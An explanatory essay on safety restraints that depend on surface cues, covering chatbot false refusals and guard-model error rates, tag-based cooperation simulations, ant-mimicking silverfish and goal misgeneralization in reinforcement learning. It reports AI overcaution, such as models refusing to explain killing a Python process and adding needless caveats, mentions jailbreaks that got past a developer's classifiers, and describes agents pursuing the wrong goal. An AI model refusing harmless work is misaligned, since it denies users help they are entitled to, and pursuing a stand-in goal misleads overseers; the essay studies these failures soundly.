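# Safety restraints that depend on surface cues, and how they fail when the cues change

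## What it means for a restraint to depend on a cue

An agent has a cue-dependent restraint if it tends to avoid doing harm only when it recognises some sign of harm, such as a scent, a colour or a violent word. Such restraints occur in ant colonies, simulated populations, programs that learn by trial and error, and chatbots. They work well as long as the sign and the harm occur together. Otherwise, the agent either does harm that it fails to recognise or holds back from something harmless.

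Suppose a chatbot refuses any request that contains the word "kill". It correctly refuses to tell someone how to kill a person, but it also refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, which is a routine computing question about stopping a running program written in the Python language. It refuses to help anyone kill weeds or kill time at an airport for the same reason. Yet it answers someone who asks how to poison a neighbour, because that request doesn't contain the word.

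Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* around pairs like this one. They wrote 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, then changed as few words as possible to make 200 unsafe counterparts. Llama 2, a chatbot model Meta released that year, fully refused 38% of the safe requests when given its original standing instructions. The researchers attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases. Such refusals still appear in later work. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reproduces an answer that declines to help with the Python process and adds that people should handle the termination of processes "in a safe and responsible manner".

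### Restraints, cues and shifts

A harm restraint is a disposition not to do something harmful that the agent could otherwise do, so a chatbot that knows no chemistry shows no restraint when it fails to explain a poison. The protected class is the set of beings or cases that the restraint ought to cover, such as the nestmates of an ant that spares its own colony. For a chatbot, it is usually the class of harmful requests, although the word "protected" fits these less well.

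A cue is an observable feature that usually goes with the protected class but does not make anything a member of it. The word "kill" is a cue because a request for help with a murder is harmful on account of the murder, and would still be harmful if it were worded differently.

The link between cue and class can weaken in two ways. In a natural shift, a change in circumstances weakens the link without anyone intending it, as when a violent word becomes the name of a popular game. In an adversarial shift, the cue is changed by a party that benefits when the restraint fails. Ants face both kinds. Emery and Tsutsui (2013), in *Recognition in a Social Symbiosis*, describe how workers recognise nestmates by hydrocarbons on the body surface. The colony's shared odour drifts, and workers keep up by constantly updating the odour they expect. Some slave-making ants have also evolved a closer chemical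 likeness to the local hosts they exploit. No ant plans this, but the shift counts as adversarial because the parasite benefits. An adversary can benefit from either kind of error, since the parasite gains when host workers spare an intruder, while a person who rewords a murder request gains when the chatbot fails to hold back.

### Language models and how they refuse

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as answering questions or translating. Chatbots run on language models. After the main round of training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on additional data to suit it to a task or change how it behaves. Fine-tuning meant to make a model safer is called safety fine-tuning.

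Reinforcement learning is training by reward and penalty. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. It is the usual form of harm restraint in a language model. Some refusals are partial. Röttger and colleagues recorded responses in which a model first objected to the idea of killing time and then suggested ways to pass it.

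A guard model is a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. In a chatbot service that uses one, either the language model can decline a request or the guard model can block the exchange. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past these safeguards and obtain harmful output. Jailbreaks that work by disguising a harmful request are adversarial shifts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate attempts to make the system act harmfully, so the term covers both kinds of shift.

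### The two errors

If a restraint follows its cue exactly, two conditional probabilities describe its mistakes:

- missed harm = P(cue absent, given harm)
- false restraint = P(cue present, given no harm)

Missed harm is measured as a share of harmful cases only, and false restraint as a share of harmless ones. In language models, false restraint is usually called false refusal. Real systems respond to more than one cue, so researchers measure what the system did rather than whether a particular cue was present. For example, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) counts how often a model flags harmless items and how often it fails to flag harmful ones.

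Hu gave a range of models the same items, about 1,400 from seven public test sets, and asked each model to flag or pass them. Roughly half the items were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Accuracy, the overall share of right decisions, can hide such differences. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini had nearly equal accuracy, 83% and 85%, yet Gemma flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. These are small or older models, so the figures are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026, but they are a good reason to always report the two error rates separately.

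Four guard models in the same study raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Part of ShieldGemma's miss rate comes from its policy, which covers only four types of harm, a narrower range than Hu tested. That is a different fault from relying on a weak cue.

Some individual errors look like cue-dependence. Llama and Mistral-7B flagged a sentence in which someone recalls coming out to their parents. OLMo did not flag a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. However, a couple of examples are not enough to establish why a model erred. That requires changing the cue while keeping the rest of the request the same.

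Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one unrelated word to the end of 20 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, refused less than 1% of the time. Ten words chosen from an earlier scan as the most likely to provoke refusal raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than matched neutral words did. Words of this kind are mostly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes. Another test used requests from a harmful set, all of which eight models had answered. Adding one harm word to these requests raised refusal in every model, by 10 to 49 points. The result on harmless requests is a fairly pure case of false restraint, though perhaps not a mere reflex, because in nearly all the refusals the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

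### A worked example

A restraint can become much less accurate when the use of its cue shifts. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and refuses whenever a certain word appears. At first the word appears in 95 of the harmful requests and 45 of the harmless ones. Then a game with that word in its title becomes popular, and the word appears in 180 harmless requests. Meanwhile, people with harmful aims have learned to avoid the word, so it appears in only 20 of their requests.

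| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 20 |
| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 80 |
| Harmless requests refused | 45 | 180 |
| Harmless requests answered | 855 | 720 |
| Missed harm | 5% | 80% |
| False restraint | 5% | 20% |
| Right decisions | 95% | 74% |

Both errors have grown at once. This can happen because they involve different requests from different people, and the words gamers use don't limit how the words of would-be poisoners change.

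The fall in accuracy from 95% to 74% understates the damage. After the shift, the word appears in 20% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, so it carries no information about harm. The chatbot would do as well, on average, by refusing one request in five at random. A chatbot that never refused would be right 90% of the time, because 90% of requests are harmless.

The share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on how common harmful requests are. Before the shift, 45 of the 140 refusals were of harmless requests. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and both error rates stayed at 5%, about five in six refusals would be mistakes.

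Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each error is. Hu combines the two errors into an average cost per request:

cost = (1 − π) × false restraint + π × λ × missed harm

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, and λ is the number of false refusals that count as much as one missed harm. With π at 0.1 and λ at 10, the invented rule has a loss of 0.095 before the shift and 0.98 after it. Refusing every request would give a loss of 0.9, so after the shift the chatbot would do better to refuse everything. If λ were 1 instead, it would do better to refuse nothing.

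### Moving the threshold

A rule that looks for a single word leaves little room for adjustment. Many guard models are finer: they turn the features of a request into a score, and a threshold t turns the score into a decision to block or allow. The two errors then depend on t:

- missed harm = P(score below t, given harm)
- false restraint = P(score at or above t, given no harm)

Lowering a guard model's threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard model that scores risk from 0 to 100, and suggests thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose platforms. Under this scheme, strict platforms also count milder material as harmful, so their lower threshold partly reflects a broader definition of harm.

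For Claude Fable 5, a language model released in June 2026, Anthropic set its guard models to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

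The overall rate of false restraint is hard to estimate. At launch, Anthropic said that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes both harmful and harmless sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model hand over to a weaker one on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general benchmark. This is probably closer to a false-restraint rate, since benchmark tasks are seldom harmful, although they are not typical of what users ask.

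Engineers often draw the trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases blocked at every threshold. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the curve, so changing the threshold does not change the curve itself. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the curve's shape also does not depend on how common harm is, provided the scores within each group keep the same distribution.

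*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of car detection by laser sensors, distinguishes two kinds of shift that also apply to requests. In the first, all the scores move up or down together. The old threshold then produces more of one error and less of the other, and a new threshold corrects this. In the second, the scores of the two groups overlap more than before. Both errors can then rise at the old threshold, and no new threshold restores the earlier performance. The invented example is an extreme case of this overlap.

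Ding and colleagues ran into a limit of this kind when they changed the definition of harm and left the content alone. They chose a fresh threshold for each level of strictness, and Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model, still did 19.2% worse on requests at the loose level than at the strict one. (The measure was F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms.)

Escaping the trade-off requires a classifier that separates the groups better. Fable 5 started with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model as a result. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful content. This check is encouraging but less precise than a measured rate of missed harm,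 so some of the improvement may have come from letting more harmful requests through.

### Why designers use cues at all

Nobody can observe the harm when a request arrives, because it depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. A restraint therefore has to depend on an observable cue, and cues differ in how closely they track the harm. A single word is a weak indicator. The meaning of the whole request, read with the rest of the conversation, is a much better one, though it can still mislead.

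Looser cues are often accurate and can be quick to check. Searching for a word takes almost no computation, and a guard model, typically smaller than the model it protects, can check each exchange quickly. The invented rule was right 95% of the time before the shift, so a designer who tested it only then would have had little reason to look for anything better. Cues can also arise without a designer. Evolution can favour individuals that help whoever carries the right tag, and training can produce a restraint that depends on a cue nobody chose, because the cue predicted harm well enough in the training examples.

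## Simulated populations that help those with the right tag

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carrier a visible trait, makes the carrier notice that trait in others, and makes the carrier favour those others. Richard Dawkins pictured the trait as a green beard in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and biologists now call this the green-beard effect. Such a gene can spread even when helping lowers the helper's own chances of reproducing, because the help goes to other carriers of the gene. Any visible trait works if carriers of the gene have it and others don't.

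That condition can fail, because a mutation can produce an animal that has the beard but doesn't help. This cheater gets help from everyone with a green beard and gives none, so it should leave more offspring than the helpers do.

Biologists long doubted that one gene, or a few closely linked ones, could produce all three effects. In 1998 Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross found a case in the red fire ant. In colonies with several queens, workers with a certain gene variant use smell to identify and kill queens that lack it. Their restraint against killing a queen therefore depends on her scent. Most simulations of the green-beard effect model help rather than killing.

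### Donating to agents with similar tags

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, gave each of 100 simulated agents two numbers. One is a tag t between 0 and 1, which other agents can see. The other is a tolerance T, which sets how different another agent's tag may be before the agent stops helping. Agent A donates to agent B if

|t(A) − t(B)| ≤ T(A)

An agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02 helps anyone whose tag lies between 0.48 and 0.52. A donation lowers the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1.

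In each generation, every agent meets three others at random and decides each time whether to donate. Each agent then compares its total score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer leaves a copy. With probability 0.1 the copy gets a new random tag, and with the same probability its tolerance changes slightly. Agents have no memory and seldom meet the same partner twice, so they cannot return favours or build reputations.

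Agents donated in 73.6% of encounters, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations. This average includes repeated collapses in the donation rate. In a typical run, tags and tolerances start out evenly spread, and agents donate about 67% of the time because they are tolerant. Less tolerant agents then do better, since they receive help from the tolerant ones and give little. By generation 70, the donation rate has fallen to 43%.

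Recovery came from small groups of agents that happened to have nearly the same tag. Their members helped one another and multiplied until one group made up 75–80% of the population. With few agents outside the group, its members lost little by being tolerant, so tolerance drifted upwards, on average from 0.010 when a group became dominant to 0.027 when it lost dominance.

This drift leaves the group open to a mutant whose tag is close enough to the others' tags to attract their help, but whose tolerance is too narrow for it to help them in return. Donation drops as the mutant's descendants take over. It recovers once they are in the majority, because they have all inherited the same tag and so help each other. In the run that Riolo and colleagues plotted, such takeovers happened at generations 226 and 356.

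The result depends heavily on some settings. With two encounters per generation instead of three, agents donated only 4.3% of the time, while increasing the number from three to ten raised the rate only to 79.2%. Raising the cost of a donation from 0.1 to 0.3 made almost no difference, but at 0.5 the rate was 24.7% and at 0.6 it was 2.2%. The need for three encounters comes partly from the copying rule. When agents were more likely to copy a partner the further ahead the partner was, one encounter per generation was enough for a donation rate of 49%.

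The copying in these simulations could equally be imitation of whoever is doing better, so the result doesn't require genes. Agents that learn from reward can also come to respond to group markers, though by a different process.

### Helping neighbours on a grid

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published another tag model in 2006. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around, so every cell has four neighbours. Each agent has one of four tags and two inherited rules. One rule determines whether it helps neighbours with the same tag, and the other whether it helps neighbours with a different tag, which gives four possible strategies.

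| Strategy | Neighbour with the same tag | Neighbour with a different tag | Share of agents at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Helps | Does not help | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Helps | Helps | 15% |
| Selfish | Does not help | Does not help | 8% |
| Traitorous | Does not help | Helps | 2% |

The grid starts empty, and each cycle has four steps:

1. An agent with random traits appears in a random empty cell.
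2. Every agent's chance of reproducing is set to 0.12, and it then meets each of its neighbours. Helping a neighbour lowers the agent's own chance by 0.01 and raises the neighbour's by 0.03.
3. Each agent reproduces with the resulting probability if there is an empty cell next to it. The offspring is a copy, except that each trait mutates with probability 0.005.
4. Each agent dies with probability 0.1.

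The shares in the table are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles. Halving or doubling the grid size, the number of tags or the cost of helping made little difference to them.

Favouring one's own tag does so well because neighbours who help each other reproduce more often. An ethnocentric agent with four neighbours like itself has a 0.12 + 4 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.20 chance of reproducing, while a selfish agent with four selfish neighbours has only the initial 0.12. Where a patch of ethnocentric agents borders a patch of selfish agents with another tag, the ethnocentric patch therefore fills empty cells faster.

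A selfish agent does best if it carries the right tag and sits inside an ethnocentric patch. It receives help from all four neighbours and gives none, so its chance of reproducing is 0.24. But its offspring settle next to it and are selfish too, so selfish agents soon have mostly each other as neighbours and lose their advantage. This limits selfishness even though the tag and the two rules mutate separately.

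### What the tag contributes

In *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, Kaznatcheev and Shultz argue that tags don't produce the cooperation in this model. They ran four versions of the model, with and without tags, and with offspring placed either next to their parents or in random cells. They repeated each version 30 times at each of six ratios of benefit to cost.

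With random placement, cooperation never took hold, whether or not agents had tags. With offspring next to their parents and no tags, it at first rose about as high as in the full model. Around cycle 300, the grid filled up and patches of cooperators began to collide with patches of selfish agents. From then on, cooperation declined without tags but held steady in the full model. The difference in cooperation between the two versions was over 40% when the benefit of help was twice its cost, and under 10% when the benefit was four times the cost.

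Where offspring are placed determines which agents meet. If offspring can land anywhere, a selfish agent is as likely as a helper to have helpers around it, and it receives the same help without giving any. Helpers mostly meet copies of themselves if offspring stay close to their parents.

Tags seem to matter much more in an earlier version of the model. Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, gave the agents scents and kept the population fixed at 2,000. With four scents, 91.0% of interactions were cooperative, compared with 15.6% when all agents smelled alike. Cooperation still depended on local placement, without which less than 1% of interactions were cooperative.

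About 80% of agents in the 2006 model still cooperate when the tags are removed and the costs and benefits stay the same. Crowding probably explains part of the gap between 80% and 15.6%. In the 2004 version only a fifth of the cells were empty, so offspring often had to settle some distance from their parents. When Axelrod and colleagues halved the empty space, cooperation fell from 91.0% to 60.0% even with the tags in place.

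*The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, goes further than Kaznatcheev and Shultz and reports that more cooperation evolves when groups are removed from the Hammond–Axelrod model altogether. That is plausible when the grid has enough room, since ethnocentric agents withhold help from neighbours that humanitarians would have helped. Together, these results favour the view that cooperation starts because relatives live near each other. How much a tag then adds depends on how much helping lowers the helper's chance of reproducing and on how crowded the grid is.

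Hamilton's own theory explains the connection with relatives. Hamilton's rule states that natural selection favours helping when

r × b > c

where r is the genetic relatedness between helper and recipient, b the benefit and c the cost. With b at 0.03 and c at 0.01, relatedness has to exceed one third. Axelrod and colleagues measured it by genetic similarity and found 0.328 between neighbours with the same scent after 2,000 periods, almost exactly at the threshold. Between neighbours with different scents it was −0.047, which means that they were slightly less alike than random members of the population. Early on, relatedness within a scent was much higher, at 0.626 after 25 periods. It fell as patches grew and same-scent neighbours came from parents that lived further apart.

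The tag is a cue to kinship, so we can rate it by the same two errors as any other cue. In the 2006 model, about 75% of neighbouring pairs are relatives, meaning they descend from the same original immigrant. Only about 5% of these related pairs have different tags, but about 34% of unrelated pairs have the same tag. The tag is thus rather poor at excluding strangers, but 89% of same-tag neighbours are still relatives because most neighbouring pairs are related.

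Tags can become a less reliable cue to kinship if they mutate more often while the rules for helping mutate as before. Once offspring have a 30% chance of getting a different tag from their parent, humanitarians overtake ethnocentric agents, because an agent that helps only its own tag now leaves out too many of its relatives. Ethnocentric agents also do worse in larger neighbourhoods, and with sixteen neighbours instead of four, they do no better than selfish ones.

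More recent work with more complex agents also finds that location matters more than recognition. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, simulated up to 2,500 agents, each controlled by a small neural network that it inherited with random changes. Agents could move, eat, reproduce and feed others, and they could see which of the agents around them were their own offspring. Parents evolved to feed their young, especially where the young struggled to survive alone. Hiding the information about offspring weakened this pattern, but scattering newborns at random weakened it considerably more, even though the agents had a perfectly reliable sign of kinship.

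### What counts as a cheater

Agents in the model by Riolo and colleagues could limit whom they helped, but they could not refuse everyone. Tolerance could not fall below zero, and an agent with zero tolerance still had to donate to any agent with exactly the same tag. A successful agent's descendants mostly shared its tag, so they had to help one another.

In 2002 Roberts and Sherratt removed that obligation by letting tolerance fall to minus one millionth, since an agent with a negative tolerance helps nobody. The donation rate dropped from 73.6% to about 1.5%. Spector and Klein later arranged the agents in a ring and let each deal only with the agents on either side, which raised the donation rate to 55.8%, and to 84.1% with a lower mutation rate.

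Even these agents can help again if a mutation raises their tolerance above zero. Stricter definitions of a cheater remove this possibility. The table gives the donation rates for four definitions, averaged over the last 1,000 of 30,000 generations and over 100 runs. In the middle column, agents can meet anyone and the mutation rate is 10%, as in the original model. In the last column, they meet only their two neighbours on a ring and the mutation rate is 1%.

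| Type of cheater | Donations, meeting anyone | Donations, meeting neighbours only |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraweak: must donate to an identical tag | 73.8% | 91.8% |
| Weak: can evolve a tolerance below zero | 3.8% | 86.6% |
| Medium: can switch donating off, and mutation can switch it on again | 1.6% | 15.7% |
| Strong: can switch donating off for good | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Strong cheaters took over under every combination of settings, usually within 10 to 20 generations. This outcome is likely by definition, since helpers can turn into cheaters but cheaters can never turn back. But mutation alone, at a rate of 1% per generation, would turn fewer than a fifth of the agents into cheaters in 20 generations, so the cheaters must have spread mainly because they left more copies.

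Medium cheaters are a fairer test because their mutations go in both directions. Donation rates with them stayed below 20% in every setting, including small neighbourhoods. The original model's designers had replied to Roberts and Sherratt that cooperation could survive such a never-donate trait under some conditions, but they gave no donation rates.

The right definition of a cheater depends on the case. A member of the population that has stopped helping may still have helpful descendants, so it resembles a weak or medium cheater. A parasite of another species, such as a bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests, cannot recover in this way. It is a strong cheater, and the risk it poses is the collapse shown in the bottom row.

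### How tightly the tag is tied to the behaviour

Cheaters arise when a mutation changes an agent's behaviour but not its tag. If most mutations that change behaviour also change the tag, most agents that stop helping also lose the tag that brought them help. Traulsen and Nowak (2007) expressed this as an exact condition in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*.

In this model, anyone can meet anyone. Cooperators help others with the same tag, and defectors help nobody. Suppose everyone starts as a red cooperator. Eventually a red defector appears, does better than the cooperators, and spreads until no cooperators are left. Later, a mutation produces a blue cooperator. A single blue cooperator gains nothing from its tag, but if a few more appear by chance, they help each other but not the red defectors. Blue cooperators then take over, until blue defectors appear. In one simulated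 population of 50, red defectors invaded after about 1,200 imitation steps, blue cooperation arose at about 4,500, and blue defectors followed at about 6,000.

Cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run if

b/c > 1 + 2u/v

Here b and c are again the benefit and cost of help, u is the rate of mutations that change only the behaviour, and v is the rate of mutations that change both behaviour and tag. A high u means defectors quickly appear under whatever tag is in use. A high v means defectors often give rise to cooperators with a new tag. The formula holds for large populations with rare mutations and weak selection. It describes averages over time, during which cooperation still breaks down repeatedly.

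How demanding the condition is depends on the link between tag and behaviour:

- **Separate genes.** Suppose one bit of genetic code sets the behaviour and L other bits set the tag, and each bit mutates with probability μ. Changing both at once takes two mutations, so u/v = (1 − μ)/(Lμ). With ten tag bits and a mutation rate of one in a thousand, help has to be worth about 200 times its cost.
- **One gene for both.** Suppose n bits set the behaviour and L of them also form part of the tag. The condition becomes b/c > (2n − L)/L. If half of the behaviour bits overlap with the tag, the benefit must be more than three times the cost. If all of them do, it only has to exceed the cost.
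- **Free imitation.** Suppose people can switch to any combination of tag and behaviour equally easily, as they might with fashions. With K tags, the condition is b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1), which is 3 for two tags and about 1.7 for four.

In the last case, more tags help cooperators even though nothing ties a fashion to good behaviour. They have more tags to start again with, and a defector that switches tags at random will seldom pick the one they are using.

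In 2006, Jansen and van Baalen studied loosely coupled tags, where one gene determines the tag and another determines the behaviour. Their agents lived in a spatial population, and cooperation reached high levels even where location alone would have supported none. Traulsen and Nowak conclude that separate genes can support cooperation only with such spatial structure. In a well-mixed population, the first case in the list applies.

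Some organisms avoid the problem because the tag and the help are physically the same thing. Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather into a stalk that carries spores, and a single gene makes a surface protein that sticks to the same protein on other cells. The sticking both identifies other cells with the gene and brings them into the group, so a cell cannot show the tag while withholding the help. When researchers mixed normal cells with cells that lacked the gene, 82% of the spores came from the normal cells because the others were left behind. Verified credentials for people who use AI systems are similar in that they are harder to separate from the person they describe than a bare claim is.

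### Silverfish that borrow a colony's scent

An ant colony's scent is a tag that outsiders can acquire. The silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila* lives in the nests of a Southeast Asian army ant, *Leptogenys distinguenda*, and steals its food. Workers normally attack intruders and spare whatever smells of the colony. Sparing a silverfish that has the scent counts here as false restraint, since no nestmate was at risk.

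von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues (2011), in *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies*, first looked into where the silverfish get the scent. They coated 60 newly hatched ants with a traceable hydrocarbon similar to the ones that make up the colony's scent, and kept them for three days with other workers, 21 silverfish and some woodlouse-like isopods. By the end, the silverfish carried about as much of the compound per square millimetre as the coated ants did, and four times as much as the adult workers. The isopods carried almost none, although their surface could hold it. Silverfish often rub themselves against young ants, which are less mobile and less aggressive, and this is very probably how they pick up the scent.

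The researchers then kept some silverfish away from the ants for six or nine days. Without contact, the borrowed scent faded. The typical amount on the body fell from 55 nanograms per square millimetre to 11 after six days and 14 after nine, compared with 106 on the workers themselves. (The six-day and nine-day groups came from different colonies, so the small rise between them means little.)

To measure the ants' reaction, von Beeren and colleagues put each silverfish into a laboratory nest with 200 workers from its own colony and recorded 50 encounters in a row. They counted an encounter as aggressive if an ant chased the silverfish, snapped at it, seized it or tried to sting it. In all four colonies, ants were more aggressive towards silverfish that had been away from the colony. The ants seized 4% of the silverfish that had stayed, 26% of those away for six days and 20% of those away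 for nine.

Those percentages come from small groups of 53, 38 and 15 animals. One colony also accounted for eight of the about ten seizures in the six-day group, as its workers seized every silverfish that came back to it. The rise in aggression in every colony is therefore better evidence than the pooled seizure rates.

Two controls count against the idea that workers attacked the isolated silverfish only because isolation had made them weak or given them a strange new smell. In the first, silverfish that had been isolated for six days spent 24 hours with young ants before the test. They smelled more like the colony again, and workers attacked them less than silverfish that had come straight from isolation. The second control used ordinary workers, which make their own scent and keep it, while silverfish have to keep renewing their copy. After nine days of isolation, these workers met aggression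 from nestmates in 5 of 2,777 encounters, compared with 3 of 2,282 for workers that had never left.

The experiment supports the tag models' basic assumption that agents treat others according to a visible sign and that an outsider can benefit by carrying it. It did not show whether ants respond to particular compounds in the scent, their proportions or the total amount, because all of these changed during isolation.

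Taking the scent directly from the ants also lets a parasite keep matching the colony's odour as it drifts, as long as the parasite stays in contact with them. A parasite that produced a fixed imitation would stop matching as the odour changed.

A silverfish cannot help the colony, which makes it a strong cheater. Yet ant colonies with silverfish don't collapse in 20 generations. One difference is that simulated cheaters replace the agents they exploit, because both compete for places in a population of fixed size, while silverfish do not take the place of ants. Workers also catch and kill some silverfish, so the restraint does not depend entirely on its cue.

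### From withholding help to attacking

Neither tag model contains a restraint against harm, because the worst an agent can do to another is withhold help. An ethnocentric agent on the grid ignores outsiders, who are no worse off than if it weren't there.

In some cases the mathematics of donation also applies to restraint. Suppose an attacker gains c and the victim loses b. An agent that holds back gives up c and spares the other a loss of b, which changes their relative scores as much as a donation would. If every agent has the same number of encounters as attacker and as possible victim, everyone's total differs from the donation model by the same amount, and selection has the same result. The agents of Riolo and colleagues come close to this, since each makes three decisions per generation and is the possible recipient in three on average.

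The equivalence fails on the grid. An agent that exchanges attacks with four neighbours would have a 0.12 + 4 × (0.01 − 0.03) = 0.04 chance of reproducing, while an agent with no neighbours would keep its 0.12. Living close together, which supports cooperation in the original model, would become dangerous. Killing would change the model further by removing the victim and freeing its cell. The 75% share of ethnocentric agents is therefore poor evidence about how often agents would spare or attack one another.

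*Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, by Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, describes a recent simulation in which agents can kill each other. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, chose each agent's actions. Fifty agents started on a grid where sugar grew, and they had to eat to survive. At each step an agent could move, stay, reproduce or attack an adjacent agent. Fights had a small random element, but the agent with more sugar nearly always won. The winner took all of the loser's sugar, and the loser died.

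Each agent also had a "gene", a number between −1 and 1 that its offspring inherited with small changes. Agents could see their neighbours' numbers but not how much sugar they had. The researchers explicitly told the agents that a greater difference between two agents' numbers made them more inclined to attack each other, but did not tell them that sugar decided fights. The researchers varied the grid size and sugar supply, and repeated each combination ten times.

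Despite the instruction, genetic difference had almost no effect on how often agents attacked. Agents stood next to another agent on 376,419 occasions and attacked on about 1.2% of them. The average genetic difference from adjacent neighbours was 0.645 for agents that attacked and 0.606 for agents that did something else. This small gap is statistically significant because there were so many decisions, but genetic difference explains less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks. Crowding had a much larger effect.

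The difference between the two numbers did affect which fights agents picked. When it was less than 0.2, the attacker was the richer one in 49% of attacks, about what chance would give, and it won 52% of the time. With larger differences, the attacker was richer in 55–60% of attacks and won 57–63%. Moroni and colleagues conclude that dissimilarity leads agents to weigh the risk before they attack, whereas they fight similar neighbours with little regard for it.

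Inherited wealth may explain the pattern more simply. A parent gives half of its sugar to its offspring, so close relatives often start out equally rich. An agent can detect its own wealth, and if it attacks more readily when it is rich, it will usually have the advantage over strangers but not over relatives with similar wealth. That would produce the same pattern without any special caution towards strangers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running a version in which relatives don't share sugar, or one in which the numbers are assigned at random.

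The agents may also have been responding to whether a tag's number was negative, which was not supposed to matter. If they had followed the instruction, attacks would have been most common between agents with opposite numbers and rare between agents with similar ones. Instead, some of the highest rates, up to 2.8%, occurred between agents that both had strongly negative numbers, while agents near zero attacked each other only about 0.5% of the time. Agents near −1 were attacked on 2.0% of occasions, compared with 1.35% for those near +1. Moroni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini may associate negative numbers with threat, in which case a minus sign did more to make an agent a target than the difference between its number and the attacker's.

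## Reinforcement-learning agents that follow the wrong marker

Agents trained by reinforcement learning start out acting more or less at random, with no inherited tags or rules for helping, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. If the thing a designer wants an agent to find always appears next to something else during training, going for either one earns the same reward, so the agent may learn to go for the wrong one.

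Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new setting still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designer rewarded. This can happen even when the designer rewarded exactly the right goal, because the agent never trained in conditions where following the marker and pursuing that goal led to different behavior.

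An agent that stops working in a new setting is usually less dangerous than one that applies intact skills to the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the first kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization*. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. "Goal" here describes only behaviour and implies nothing about desires. They also found skilled pursuit of the wrong goal without reinforcement learning. They showed a language model ten worked algebra examples, each of which included asking for the values of two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered.

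### Coins at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. Layouts vary, but Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places. It generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies on the way.

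The agent could have been heading for the wall or just heading right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different stand-ins for the coin, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

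Shah and colleagues replicated the result with another training algorithm and ten random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a training run's random choices). Their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it was probably collecting coins only by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

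More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In the replication, agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

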